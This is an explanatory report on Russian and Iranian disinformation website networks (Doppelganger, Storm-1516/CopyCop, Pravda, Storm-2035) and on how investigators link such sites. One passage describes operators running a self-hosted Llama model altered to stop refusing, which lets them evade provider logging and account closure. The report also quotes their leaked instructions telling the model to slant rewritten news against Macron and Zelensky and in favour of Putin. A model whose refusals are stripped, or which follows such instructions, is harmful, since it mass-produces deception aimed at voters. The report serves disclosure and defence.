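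A domain name has a name and an ending, such as .de or .com. A newspaper that owns its name under one ending does not automatically own it under the others, and 1,589 endings were available. Der Spiegel's address ends in .de, so the operators bought "spiegel" with the ending .ltd. They also misspelt names, dropping a letter from 20 Minutes. The owner of a domain can put any words in front of it. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found that one fake Bild domain had an address beginning "www-bild-de", and a hurried reader may look no further. Afnic's *Municipales 2026* (2026), a warning from the association that manages French .fr addresses, lists letter swaps that are harder to spot, such as "rn" in place of "m".

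Copying a newspaper's design is easy because a browser has to download the layout, logo and pictures to show the page. On a cloned Guardian page that EU DisinfoLab examined, the article was false but the surrounding links led to the real newspaper, so a suspicious reader who clicked on another section would have found nothing wrong.

The clones also showed different pages to different visitors, depending on the exact address requested and the visitor's rough location, which the server inferred from their internet address. A person in Germany who opened the full link to a German article saw the fake. Anyone who shortened the link to the home page was sent to the real newspaper's site, and visitors from outside Germany got "Old Sultan", a fairy tale by the Brothers Grimm. In *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger*, which covers the technical side of the investigation, the Swedish foundation Qurium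 traced both features to Keitaro, a commercial program from Estonia. Keitaro responded that its licence prohibits such use and that it deactivates accounts when it receives evidence.

These rules hid the clones from many people who might have reported them. A moderator in another country checking a German user's complaint could have seen a fairy tale or the genuine Bild instead. The rules also limited the stories' spread, since a German article forwarded to a friend in Austria would not open there.

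Some cloned sites cited others as evidence. In July 2022 a copy of the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine ran a poll asking readers whether they would rather live in Poland, Ukraine or Russia. On 22 July a cloned Bild site reported, with a video, that 68% of the Ukrainians who answered wanted to live in Russia. Qurium doubted that such polls counted votes. In similar polls on a Bild clone, the page's code contained the results before anyone had voted, and the percentages added up to 95.

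EU DisinfoLab called the Doppelganger campaign sophisticated but unsuccessful, because most of its engagement came from fake likes the operators had bought. The operators continued even after T-Online exposed them. Khatsenkova (2023) reported for Euronews that in June 2023 French authorities said the campaign had copied Le Monde, Le Figaro, Le Parisien and 20 Minutes and had also targeted the foreign ministry. By 2024 the campaign had reached the United States, and DFRLab's *Doppelganger* (2024) describes fake versions of the Washington Post and Fox News.

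### The seizure of September 2024

On 4 September 2024, two months before the presidential election, the United States announced the seizure of 32 Doppelganger domains. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation*, the Russian companies Social Design Agency, Structura and ANO Dialog had used them. Citing the operators' meeting notes and project proposals, the department alleged that the companies worked under the direction of the Russian presidential administration. Two years earlier, EU DisinfoLab could not name an operator and had not ruled out that someone was imitating Russians.

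The legal case rested on sanctions, money laundering and trademark law, not on whether the articles were false. Social Design Agency, Structura and the Kremlin official in charge, Sergei Kiriyenko, were under US sanctions, so using American domain names for their benefit broke sanctions law. Payments for the domains then counted as money laundering. Clones such as washingtonpost.pm also infringed registered trademarks, which is a crime. The trademark argument applied to only some of the domains. CircleID's *A DNS Investigation of the 32 Doppelganger Websites* found that only half seemed to imitate real news or information sources. The others included invented brands such as Reliable Recent News (RRN), where the operation stored much of its material.

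After a government seizes a site's domain, the operator can republish the articles under another one. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identified twelve replacement sites, most of them online within 24 hours. The operators had registered some of the domains seconds apart. They kept the old names, changed only the endings to .cc, .co, .pw or .so, and restored the archives, including RRN posts from as early as March 2022. The sites kept publishing at the same pace. By the end of September, RRN had more than 31,000 articles, but probably only a few thousand distinct stories, because it published many of them in up to nine languages.

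The replacements that DFRLab names, such as 50 States of Lie and Across the Line, are all invented outlets. An operator has a reason to restore an invented outlet because it has an archive and perhaps some regular visitors. A clone needs neither, so the operator can create a new one for the next false article.

The seizure still forced the operators to rebuild their traffic, because every advertisement, post and search result that pointed to a seized domain stopped working. DFRLab found no evidence that social media users were sharing the replacement sites widely, and X had suspended many of the accounts that promoted them. But few people had been reading the sites before the seizure either, so its effect on readers is hard to measure.

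Doppelganger was still moving its sites to new addresses in 2026. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) analyses 48 of the operation's domains and finds that the operators bought them in two bursts, in mid-2022 and September 2024. DomainTools, which sells data on domain names, infers much about the operators' planning from such patterns, but the moves themselves are easy to trace. After losing RRN's .media address, the operators used one ending in .so, and RRN now has a Turkish address. Somebody else has taken over one of RRN's oldest addresses and uses it to expose the operation.

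### Invented outlets: from DCWeekly to hundreds of sites

Storm-1516's website network, CopyCop, became known in late 2023 through DCWeekly, a site that posed as a Washington news outlet. By May 2024 researchers had counted 167 sites. The network grew in batches, often just before an election. Recorded Future's reports describe the largest ones:

| When the sites were registered or found | Number | Audience |
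|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 May 2024 | 120 | American, before the presidential election |
| By February 2025 | 94 | German, before the federal election |
| 29 January 2025 | 35 | American |
| February to June 2025 | 141 | French |

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts about 300 new CopyCop sites in 2025 by September. These include smaller groups, such as nine sites for a fictional fact-checking organisation called Truefact. Some of the nine published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which CopyCop had not used before. With a language model, adding a language takes little more than a change to the instructions, even if no one on the staff can read the result.

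Recorded Future found that only six of the 35 American sites had been used to launch fabricated stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news. The operators register sites in batches and let them run until they need a site.

### How the sites make their articles

The operators start with articles from other outlets. In its first study of the network, Recorded Future (2024) found more than 300 articles on a single site, New York News Daily, that cited the Russian state agencies RIA Novosti or TASS. For the sites aimed at the US election, the operators took most of their material from conservative American outlets, including Breitbart and the New York Post, and from Russian media (Recorded Future, 2024).

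A program sends each article to a language model with instructions to rewrite it and return the headline and body text in JSON, a format that labels each part so that other software can place it correctly on the page. The site then publishes the result, usually under an invented reporter's name. Nobody has to read the article at any point, so the operators can produce large numbers of them, and mistakes reach the public.

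One of these mistakes revealed the instructions. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 articles from 84 of the network's French sites and compared them with 2,385 articles from the French press. In one article, about Jeffrey Epstein, the model had added a report on how well it had followed ten instructions. They told it to:

- extract the article, rewrite it in French and make it different while keeping its essence and characters
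- leave out any mention of other media
- condemn Emmanuel Macron, Volodymyr Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership
- focus on France's economic problems if the article mentioned them
- write positively about Vladimir Putin
- avoid writing about people who were not in the original

The model's output covered nearly every point. According to the output, the original did not mention the French economy, but the model had subtly added some criticism of global economic systems anyway.

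The other articles fit these instructions. Quoted sentences made up 32% of sentences in the real press and 11% on the CopyCop sites, as one would expect from a model told not to mention other media. The CopyCop articles were also vaguer and more negative, and they grew more negative towards the end. One article on thefts of expensive bicycles concluded that Macron's government had ignored the thefts and made the economy worse. The two sets also differ in who wrote them, for what purpose and for how many outlets, and any of these differences could affect the style. But given the checklist, the operators' instructions are the most likely explanation for much of the difference.

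### Why the filler matters

An article accusing a president of a crime would convince few people if it were the only one on a site, but among fifty ordinary articles on football, local courts and the weather, it looks like one item in a newspaper. Visitors who click around find sections, bylines and an archive going back months. The filler also gives the site a history of regular posts before the operators need it.

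In 2024 Recorded Future judged that people had probably written the fabricated, planted stories by hand. It also found that the AI-written articles received little or no amplification on social media. The operators save their promotion for the planted stories. The AI-written articles around those stories make them look like news, but the language model does not make the stories themselves more convincing.

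Sites in the network sometimes cite one another as sources. On 25 June 2025, the invented outlet Courrier France 24 published an article claiming that the French nuclear company Orano was involved in burying waste in an Armenian national park. Two days later, a site imitating Armenia's Green Party repeated the accusation and cited "French media reports", linking to the Courrier France 24 article. A reader who followed the link would have found a source that looked independent. Accounts that regularly spread the network's material then shared both articles.

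The filler can carry opinions as well. *Local French media outlets imitated as part of Russian propaganda strategy* (Nilsson-Julien, 2025) describes an article about a real event, the sentencing of Gaël Perdriau, mayor of Saint-Étienne. The article's final paragraph called for support for "leaders such as President Putin" as a contrast to corrupt European politicians. A reader in Saint-Étienne would probably find this odd, so the instructions that slant the filler also weaken the disguise.

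### The shift to self-hosted models

A company that offers a language model over the internet can refuse requests, log them and close accounts. An operator who runs an open model on their own computers avoids all three. Recorded Future concluded that CopyCop had very likely done this, using a version of Meta's open Llama 3 model that had been altered so it no longer refused requests. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the servers.

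Several clues suggest that Dougan ran a Llama model on his own machine. At a discussion in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that there were "no very good models" for spreading Russian news and said that Western ones had to be trained from a Russian perspective. He had asked TASS for access to its articles to do this, and he mentioned an uncensored version of Llama. A French television interview showed a script on his screen that starts Ollama, a program for running models locally. One leftover passage gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023, close to the March 2023 cutoff of the Llama 3 version that Recorded Future considered the best match.

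Icard and colleagues tested the Llama attribution by having seven models rewrite both the CopyCop articles and the real press articles, then measuring how many characters each model changed. Language models tend to change AI-written text less than human writing when they rewrite it. Five of the seven, including all three suspected Llama models, changed the CopyCop articles less. But the difference was largest for Mistral, a French model that nobody had suspected. The result is good evidence that a machine wrote the articles but much weaker evidence about which model it was, and Icard and colleagues suggest that the operators may have used Mistral models too.

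Running their own models also caused problems for the operators. The models they are suspected of using are small, and removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. Recorded Future found published model replies containing complaints that the input text was unclear and requests for more context.

### French local news in late 2025

In April 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, noted that Storm-1516 was attacking France without a network of French sites, but by the autumn it had one. NewsGuard (2025) examined 139 sites created between February and August, most of the group that Recorded Future had found, and gave the network a reliability score of 7.5 out of 100. Some sites had names resembling those of real news outlets. TV France 2 echoed the public channel France 2, and Courrier France 24 combined the names of a weekly magazine and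 a television station. The operators registered TV France 2 on 22 July and two days later used it to publish a false story that the state had sold control of the electricity company EDF to a Ukrainian politician.

About 20 of the roughly 140 sites imitated the regional press, according to Defence24, a Polish defence news site. Voters turn to local papers before municipal elections, which France was due to hold in 2026. A national story also seems less likely to be part of a foreign campaign when it appears in a local paper, and few readers know every small title in a neighbouring region.

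Output rose as the elections approached. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, examined 85 sites that were still active in November 2025. The video version of the Euronews report, on Dailymotion, gives the group's count as 14,000 articles since February, more than 5,000 of them since late October. The written version gives 4,000 for the whole period, presumably a misprint, since the last month's total alone is higher. At the later rate, each site was publishing about two articles a day, which is modest for a newspaper and therefore plausible.

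The operators sometimes combined invented outlets with clones. On 24 November someone anonymously registered a site that copied the name of Fdesouche, a real right-wing French outlet, and linked to the outlet's real social media accounts. A week later pro-Russian accounts were circulating a forged test result showing that Macron had a below-average IQ, and the cloned site carried the same story.

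Dougan told NewsGuard that he had never heard of the French sites but had no doubt about the quality of their news. A year later, hackers published data from his devices, and Hock (2026) reports in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* that a Moscow think tank had financed his work.

### The Pravda network

VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and counted 193 sites, as European-Security's *Europe Facing the Russian Information Offensive* notes. The network's software collects posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian state media and official accounts, translates them and publishes them on sites aimed at particular countries. The network uses no invented reporters and publishes few original stories. It barely hides its sympathies, since "Pravda" means "truth" in Russian and was the name of the Soviet Communist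 Party's newspaper, but it does hide who runs it. Its sites make one government's output look like the press of many countries.

CopyCop sites surround a few planted stories with copied material, while the Pravda sites publish only copied material and benefit from its volume. A claim that appears in thirty languages can turn up in a search in any of them, and AI chatbots can use the same pages as sources.

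The network can also carry other operations' stories into new languages. In June 2025, two CopyCop sites posing as American local outlets, Silver City News and WVAL News, cited what they said was leaked NATO intelligence to report that Russia was planning an unprecedented attack on Ukraine. InfoDefense, another Russian network, spread the story in Slovenia, and Pravda's Balkan site then republished it. Readers saw a report in a familiar language that seemed to come from an American newspaper, with no obvious Russian source.

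A mass republisher is easier to recognise than an invented outlet, though recognising it does not reduce its output. Its pages are near-duplicates of public Telegram posts and agency reports, and its sites publish more than a newsroom could write.

### Where the disguise fails

The Silver City News article ended with a comment from the language model describing its rewrite as "a clear and concise summary". Leftover text like this is the most common failure. Columbia Journalism Review's *Russian disinformation networks ramp up attacks on European elections* quotes a headline that began "Sure, here's a short title". Icard and colleagues used a language model to search for leftovers and found 238 affected articles, about one in eleven. Of these, 115 contained comments on the model's task, 81 contained a claimed identity, often that of an expert with more than 30 years' experience, and 42 switched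 into English. These counts are approximate because nobody checked them by hand.

At that rate, a visitor who reads one article will probably notice nothing. But the leftovers appeared on 50 of the 84 sites, so an investigator who can search a whole site has a good chance of finding one. Operators could remove most of them with a simple filter, so a site without them may still be machine-generated.

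Invented reporters are another weak point. Recorded Future found more than 1,000 author profiles across the 120 sites of May 2024, about eight per site, and none had the history a real reporter usually has, such as former employers, colleagues and old articles. That may be why the operators later stole the names and photographs of real journalists, since a quick search would turn up a real person. An article on a fake site aimed at Moldova, for example, carried the name of the Romanian journalist Radu Dumitrescu.

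Hurried construction leaves other traces. Several Truefact sites still had "The World Times", the design template's sample title, at the top. A Doppelganger site aimed at Americans used European date formats. After the 2024 seizure, some of Doppelganger's replacement pages still linked to pictures, videos and articles on the sites they replaced, and those links break once the old domain is gone. Honest sites often have dead links too, but if a supposedly new outlet's missing pictures were hosted on a seized domain, that is strong evidence that it belongs to the same operation. Investigators can also use shared traces like these to link sites to each other.

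### What blocking achieves

Companies that sell and manage domains can switch one off, but they need a reason. EU DisinfoLab (2024) sets out the main routes: someone can complain to the registrar (the company that sold the domain), a trademark owner can formally dispute the name, or a publisher can send a copyright notice to the company hosting the copied pages. These routes suit clones, because a real newspaper can show that someone has taken its name and design. Invented outlets give fewer grounds for complaint. Publishers may not recognise their own articles once an outlet has rewritten them, and the instruction to leave out other media helps hide the source.

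The registry that manages a domain ending may have no say over what a site publishes. Afnic (2026) states in the notes to its transparency report that it has no power to act against illegal content and that moderation is not its role. Domain rules can still allow action that doesn't depend on a site's content. NewsGuard found that the French sites either named no owner or gave made-up company names, which breaks French law and can be acted on without proving any article false.

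Action against a single site usually comes late. In 2024 the invented British outlet London Crier published a false story that Zelensky had bought King Charles's house, Highgrove, for $20 million. The site's registrar suspended the domain on 20 June, but by then the Russian embassy in South Africa had reposted the story and fact-checkers had begun debunking it.

From March 2025, the operators placed copies of French sites inside one another's domains, so that if a registrar removed one site, its pages would stay online under another site's domain. This protects against the loss of single domains but not against the closure of a whole batch. All 84 French sites in the study by Icard and colleagues have since shut down. Some disappeared while the researchers were still collecting articles, so the collection includes only what was still online.

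Exposing and then closing CopyCop's sites removed more than the American seizure did for Doppelganger, whose sites returned within a day. But it took months, and the sites had published thousands of articles by then. It also did not end the operation behind them. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes a new campaign in September 2026 to persuade people abroad that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania cannot defend themselves.

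## How investigators link one website to another

Researchers could link hundreds of sites to CopyCop only because the supposedly unrelated newspapers shared technical traces. Setting up a website involves registering a domain, renting server space, obtaining an encryption certificate, installing publishing software and often adding code that counts visitors. Each step leaves a record that outsiders can look up, and an operator building many sites tends to reuse the same accounts and settings.

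A shared trace is strong evidence that two sites are linked if few unrelated sites share it. The table ranks the main traces from strongest to weakest, but the order is approximate. For example, a server hosting five sites can be better evidence than a certificate covering hundreds of a reseller's customers.

| Shared trace | Why it suggests one operator | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising code | One account collects the money | An IT firm manages adverts for several clients |
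| Encryption certificate | The applicant proved control of every domain on it | A reseller put its customers on one certificate |
| Registrant's email or phone number | People rarely give a stranger's contact details | A web agency registered domains for its clients |
| Analytics code | One account receives all the visitor figures | An IT firm manages both sites, or someone copied a page with its code |
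| Leftover files | They often come from the operator's own work | Both owners hired the same designer |
| Hosting address | The sites run on the same server | Cheap hosting puts many strangers on one server |
| Registration date | Operators buy domains in batches | Customers buy more than 100,000 domains a day |
| Template | Operators copy a finished site to make the next | The theme is popular |

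### Registration records

Anyone can look up when a domain was bought and through which company. Most records once included the buyer's name, but privacy services and European data protection law now hide most names, according to Indicator, a publication for online investigators. Investigators therefore depend on old copies of the records and on details that someone forgot to hide. DomainTools' *RDAP and BGP in Investigative Journalism* describes a case in which analysts traced an unhidden phone number to a Telegram account. The two main domains in the case, created a week apart in 2022, also shared a hosting address and mail servers.

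Domain registration dates are most useful when combined with other traces. Five sites in the Pravda network, which republishes Russian state material in many languages, have domains registered on 24 June 2023. VIGINUM (2024) found that they also shared a server in Russia, a page structure, sections and external links. Thousands of unrelated people registered domains that day, but it is very unlikely that five of them also built the same site on the same server.

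### Hosting addresses and redirects

Every server has an IP address, the number that browsers use to reach it. Operators can hide that address behind a delivery network such as Cloudflare, which passes pages on to visitors and shows only its own address. Two sites can therefore share a Cloudflare address without sharing an owner, or run on the same hidden server while showing different addresses. DomainTools found 34 IP addresses for 48 Doppelganger domains, and many of the addresses belonged to Cloudflare.

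Investigators can also compare nameservers, the servers that record each domain's address. DomainTools considers them a better clue than IP addresses because operators change them less often. But Cloudflare gives many customers the same nameservers. *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario* (Sadeghi, 2024) reports that CopyCop sites shared nameservers. AntiBot4Navalny, a volunteer group that tracks Russian operations, judged that one account had "most likely" registered the sites, but that the shared nameservers did not prove it.

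Redirects can connect sites that share no address. In *Inside Doppelganger*, Bernhard, Hock and Thust (2024) followed a link from X to a forged Spiegel article. Doppelganger's accounts posted links to thousands of throwaway domains. These led to about a tenth as many domains, which in turn led to only four, all run by one customer of a hosting company in Finland. The four domains sent German visitors on to the fake newspaper. Advertisers use similar chains, so a redirect alone isn't evidence of an influence operation. The evidence linking the throwaway domains is that they all sent visitors through the same four.

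Bernhard and colleagues also traced many of the throwaway domains to TNSecurity, a company registered at 124 City Road in London. Well over 5,000 companies use that address, so sharing it is weak evidence of a connection to TNSecurity.

### Certificates

An encryption certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the right site. One certificate can list several domains, and the issuing authority must first check that the applicant controls each of them. Public logs record these certificates, so investigators can search for domains that share one.

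Ansari and Johnson, of the security company Infoblox, join certificates that share a domain into chains. If one certificate covers domains A, B and C, another covers C, D and E, and a third covers E, F and G, then C and E connect all seven domains, even though A and G never appear on the same certificate. The method can also connect unrelated domains. If C belongs to a reseller that adds customers' domains to its own certificates, A and G may have nothing to do with each other. Ansari and Johnson therefore filter out delivery networks and resellers.

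Researchers have also used these records to look for suspicious sites before anyone shares their articles. *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* (2020) describes a program that used domain, certificate and hosting details to classify sites as disinformation, real news or other. In a preliminary trial, it found disinformation sites that nobody had reported. The program classifies sites by type but can't show that two sites share an owner.

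### Analytics and advertising codes

Website owners who use Google Analytics to count visitors put a code in their pages that identifies their account. Many use one account for all their sites, and anyone can read the code in a page's source. Global Voices' *Open-Source Information Reveals Pro-Kremlin Web Campaign* (2015) describes how the analyst Lawrence Alexander used such a code that year to connect a group of pro-Kremlin sites. He could tell from the code that the sites shared a manager, but not who it was. He then found an email address in registration records that most of the sites had in common, which led him to more sites that were still under construction.

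A code for AdSense, Google's service for placing adverts, is stronger evidence because Google checks the account holder's bank details. Mintal, Kalman and Fabián (2021), in *Hide and seek in Slovakia*, searched for both kinds of code on Slovak sites that a media watchdog had listed as untrustworthy. In 2019, 14 of the 46 sites shared a code with at least one other site, and in 2021, 12 of 65 did. Most of the sites seemed to have separate owners.

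Some of the matches were odd, connecting listed sites to a local charity, a matchmaking portal and a shop selling underwear. One code linked a notorious site to a well-known actor's page and to a newspaper published by a state-funded cultural institution. An IT company was at the centre of that group, so the connection may have been purely commercial, although one of the company's managers had backed the notorious site. The shared code was gone from the actor's page by 2021, but Mintal and colleagues could still have found it because their program also reads archived copies of pages.

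Gaucheler (2026), in *The Networks Behind the Headlines*, applied the method to the US midterms. The journalist Judd Legum had identified six sites posing as independent local news outlets. Their Google codes led to seven more domains, including attack sites against Democratic candidates and the home page of One Nation, a conservative advocacy group. The news-style sites carried notices that One Nation or a Republican-aligned fundraising committee had paid for them, so the network was not covert. The notices also confirmed the connection, which a shared code alone can't do, so Gaucheler treats a shared code as a lead.

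Analytics code can mislead investigators when a site is cloned. Anyone who copies a newspaper's page may copy its analytics code too, which would make the newspaper look like the owner of the forgery.

### Leftover files and templates

Archived copies of two early sites in the Pravda network, one about Crimea and one about Sochi, displayed the logo of TigerWeb, a web agency in occupied Crimea. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) also found a customer review of TigerWeb, posted by one of the sites, about its order for a Crimean news aggregator. The logo therefore shows that TigerWeb built the sites, but not that it runs them.

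Someone working on Doppelganger mistakenly uploaded a whole screenshot to a Facebook advert instead of the picture cropped from it. Bernhard and colleagues report that the screenshot showed a staff chat with a link to a fake Le Parisien article, beside icons for other chats that included a Statue of Liberty, a pizza and a beer mug. The screenshot connected the fake French article to what appeared to be teams for the United States, Italy and Germany.

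Identical templates are the weakest evidence that two websites are linked, because thousands of legitimate sites use the same commercial themes and a new server often shows the same default page no matter who rents it.

### Finding copied text

Investigators can also link sites that publish near-duplicate articles. To find these, a program cuts each text into shingles, which are overlapping sequences of words. The sentence "The mayor has secretly sold the old harbour to investors" has eight three-word shingles, starting with "the mayor has", "mayor has secretly" and "has secretly sold". Changing "sold" to "given" alters the three shingles that contain that word and leaves the other five intact.

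Jaccard similarity is the number of shingles that two texts share, divided by the number of different shingles in both together:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The two sentences share 5 shingles and have 8 + 8 − 5 = 11 distinct shingles in total, so J = 5/11, or about 0.45. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no shared shingles score 0. A single edit lowers the score less in a longer text. Changing one word in the middle of a 200-word article leaves J at 195/201, or 0.97.

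Comparing every pair in a collection of 10,000 articles takes about 50 million comparisons. MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s to find duplicate web pages, makes each comparison much faster. A hash function turns every shingle into a number that looks random but is always the same for that shingle, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each text. In the example, each of the 11 shingles is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two texts' smallest numbers match only if that shingle is one of the 5 they share. The chance of a match is therefore 5/11, which equals J.

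One hash function gives only a yes or a no, so the program uses many. With 200 hash functions, the two sentences would agree on about 91, give or take 7, and the share that agree is the estimate of J. The program reduces each article to 200 numbers, whatever its length. It can also skip most pairs of articles. If it splits the 200 numbers into 40 groups of five and compares only articles that match on all five numbers in at least one group, it will find nearly every pair with J = 0.8 while checking only about 1% of pairs with J = 0.2.

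Paraphrasing defeats this method. If someone changes every fifth word of a long article, J falls to 0.25. If they change every third word, the two versions share no three-word shingle and J is 0, though two thirds of the words are the same. A language model asked to rewrite an article usually changes more words than that and also reorders sentences. Our sentence might become "Without telling residents, the city's leader let financiers buy its historic port", which shares no shingle with the original.

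Sentence embeddings recover part of the match. A model converts each sentence into a list of several hundred numbers, a vector, after training on examples so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value near 1 means that the sentences are close in meaning, so a paraphrase should score well above an unrelated sentence. Some models can also match translations.

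But two reporters who cover the same harbour sale independently will also write sentences with similar meanings. Even "The mayor has refused to sell the old harbour to investors" may score high, because it has nearly the same subject and vocabulary. If a program wrongly matched only one unrelated pair in a thousand, comparing 10,000 articles with one another would produce about 50,000 false matches. Investigators therefore also need evidence that independent reporters would not share, such as the same pictures or the same mistakes.

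### How Clemson traced DCWeekly

Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University began with a false story. In October 2023, social media posts claimed that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York. The evidence was a video of a supposed former employee, whom the Italian news site Open identified as a student and salon manager living in St Petersburg. In *Infektion's Evolution* (2023), Linvill and Warren found that DCWeekly was the only apparently American news outlet that had carried the story.

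Investigators first checked whether the outlet was real. Its "About Us" page described a weekly paper more than 20 years old, but no such paper had existed. Jessica Devlin, the named author of the Cartier story, had no other record as a journalist, and her photograph was of the writer Judy Batalion. These checks showed that the outlet was fake but did not identify who had created it.

The domain had connections to news sites from at least 2017, went inactive in late 2018 and returned in April 2021. Because a domain can change hands during such a gap, only records from the relaunch onwards are good evidence about the later owner.

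When DCWeekly relaunched, its domain pointed to an IP address shared with several other sites, all linked to Dougan. They included his personal site, a gossip site about the Florida sheriff's office where he had worked, two sites selling his books and one for a security firm called Falcon Eye Tech. The shared address is much stronger evidence of a connection to him than it would be on ordinary shared hosting, where the other sites would have been a random mix of businesses and blogs.

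Three more details supported the same conclusion. An early registration record listed the domain's owner as "Mark Dugan". The name could have been false, but few people would have had a reason to choose it in 2021. DCWeekly and Falcon Eye Tech shared an encryption certificate, and the first author on both sites' WordPress systems was called "Devlin", the surname later given to the invented correspondent. The security researcher Kyle Ehmke and others had already noticed these connections.

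For its first two years, DCWeekly copied stories from other outlets, and a simple program replaced their names with its own. As a result, it introduced Jim Hoft, founder of the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit, as "the founder of DCWeekly". Matching shingles would have caught such copying easily. From 20 September 2023, however, the site published more than a hundred stories a day that appeared word for word nowhere else. Linvill and Warren noticed that most had the same pictures as a Fox News story on the same subject from the same day. Under 1% of the new stories also contained part of the language model's instructions, including one not to mention Fox News.

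DCWeekly had moved behind Cloudflare by the time the study appeared, so anyone investigating it then would have needed old records to find the shared address. Later accounts sometimes overstate the finding. Sadeghi writes that the site was on an IP address "belonging to" Dougan, but Clemson showed only that it had shared an address with his sites.

Dougan denied any connection, but Sadeghi, who questioned him for months, found further evidence of one. Nearly all the sites in the network used the same tracking code as Falcon Eye Tech. One evening several of the sites named their founder as "U.R. McKenzie", after Sadeghi's first name, and the text disappeared ten minutes later. On 31 March 2024, Dougan also told her about the London Crier's Highgrove story, three days before the site published it.

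## Accounts whose profiles link to the operation's own outlets

Investigators can use profile links to look for accounts that advertise a known fake news site, or to check which site a known fake account advertises.

An accusation that a candidate is corrupt seems better informed when it comes from an "associate editor" with a newspaper's address in the profile than when it comes from a stranger. The accounts also help the site, because an outlet whose staff have faces and social media accounts looks more like a newsroom. The link takes readers from the platform to the site, so the operator may keep some of them if the platform closes the account.

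A bio link also lets operators keep the address out of their posts. Instagram does not make addresses in captions clickable, so most people who want visitors put the link in their profile. Other platforms may show posts with outside links to fewer people, or block the addresses of known fake sites. It is unclear how often operators choose bio links for these reasons, and some also put links in posts.

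### Peace Data

On 1 September 2020 Facebook announced that it had removed 13 accounts and two pages that promoted Peace Data, a site posing as an independent news organisation. Facebook's *August 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) linked the accounts and pages to people involved in earlier activity by the Internet Research Agency.

In *IRA Again*, an analysis for Graphika, Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020) identified six personas with AI-generated faces who posed as the outlet's staff. Jake Sullivan, supposedly an American living in the Czech Republic, edited the English pages, and Ali Ahmed Ghanem edited the Arabic ones. Alex Lacusta and Albert Popescu were associate editors, Alice Schultz handled communications and Salim Mokhtari was a freelance journalist. Between them they used Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn, and a reader who looked up Lacusta on a second platform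 would have found the same persona with the same employer.

The profiles pointed to a site with more than 700 articles, over 500 of them in English. The site's staff were fake, but many of its writers were real. The operators advertised on freelancing sites for people to write about war, corruption and abuse of power. In one advert, they offered a fixed $75 an article and asked for the "freelancers with the lowest rates". Some of the recruits already wrote for other outlets, while others had never been paid to write before. The recruits gave the operators fluent English and real bylines, and some shared their articles from their own accounts.

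Only about 5% of the English articles were mainly about the US election or its candidates, and these attacked Joe Biden and Kamala Harris as well as Donald Trump. Lacusta posted links to the articles in Facebook groups for democratic socialists and progressives, and in two groups that urged voters to leave the Democratic Party. Nimmo and colleagues saw this as an attempt to build a left-wing audience and steer it away from Biden.

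A tip from the FBI about activity outside Facebook exposed the network, and the profiles then helped investigators look for the rest of it. Many of the Twitter and LinkedIn accounts had disappeared in early August, but Nimmo and colleagues found traces of them, including saved copies of Twitter profiles, by searching Google for the outlet's name.

They had high confidence that the operators ran Lacusta's account because both his profile and the Peace Data website listed him as an editor. Anyone can claim to work for a newspaper, but if the newspaper's site also lists that person, whoever controls the site has confirmed the connection.

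When the researchers overlaid the six portraits, the eyes lined up. Sullivan had two Facebook friends, one of whom was Lacusta. Lacusta tweeted only from Monday to Friday, within a shift of roughly eight hours. A post on the Arabic page got eight likes on 19 May, and almost the same post got more than 9,600 the next day, which suggests that someone bought the likes. The English page had only 198 likes in late August.

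### Storm-2035

Some Twitter accounts openly advertised EvenPolitics, a site registered in June 2020. *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022) describes their network, which had 37 accounts and 109,410 tweets. It was one of six removed networks whose data Twitter gave to researchers in October 2022. Most of the accounts posed as American liberals, with bios such as "#ProudDemocrat #BLM", and one seemed to be a Trump supporter. Three bios claimed that the account's owner contributed to EvenPolitics. The site linked to an official account, which apparently had a back-up.

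The links led to a site that advertised work by "professional and amateur writers", but most of its stories seemed to be plagiarised from the Guardian, Newsweek, the Los Angeles Times and others.

The security company Mandiant had already linked the accounts to the site and judged, with low confidence, that the operation supported Iranian political interests. Twitter then found technical signs that the accounts were in Iran. DiResta and colleagues caution that a skilled operator can fake such signs, and that a location does not prove that a state was involved.

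Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) found the site still publishing about ten articles a week that August, after its accounts were gone. It was one of four sites in an Iranian network that Microsoft named Storm-2035. Nio Thinker, which was aimed at liberals, called Trump a "raving mad litigiosaur", while Savannah Time claimed to be a trusted source of conservative news in Savannah, Georgia. The operators were probably using AI tools to reword articles stolen from US publications. Microsoft had not yet seen significant promotion of the sites on social media.

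A week later, OpenAI found accounts that belonged to the same operation. *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) describes ChatGPT users who generated articles for five sites, including the three named above, and short comments for a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account. Some of the X accounts posed as progressives and others as conservatives, and the posts included both #DumpKamala and #DumpTrump. The Instagram account posed as a supporter of Scottish independence. Meta recognised it as part of an Iranian network that it had disrupted in December 2022, according to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024).

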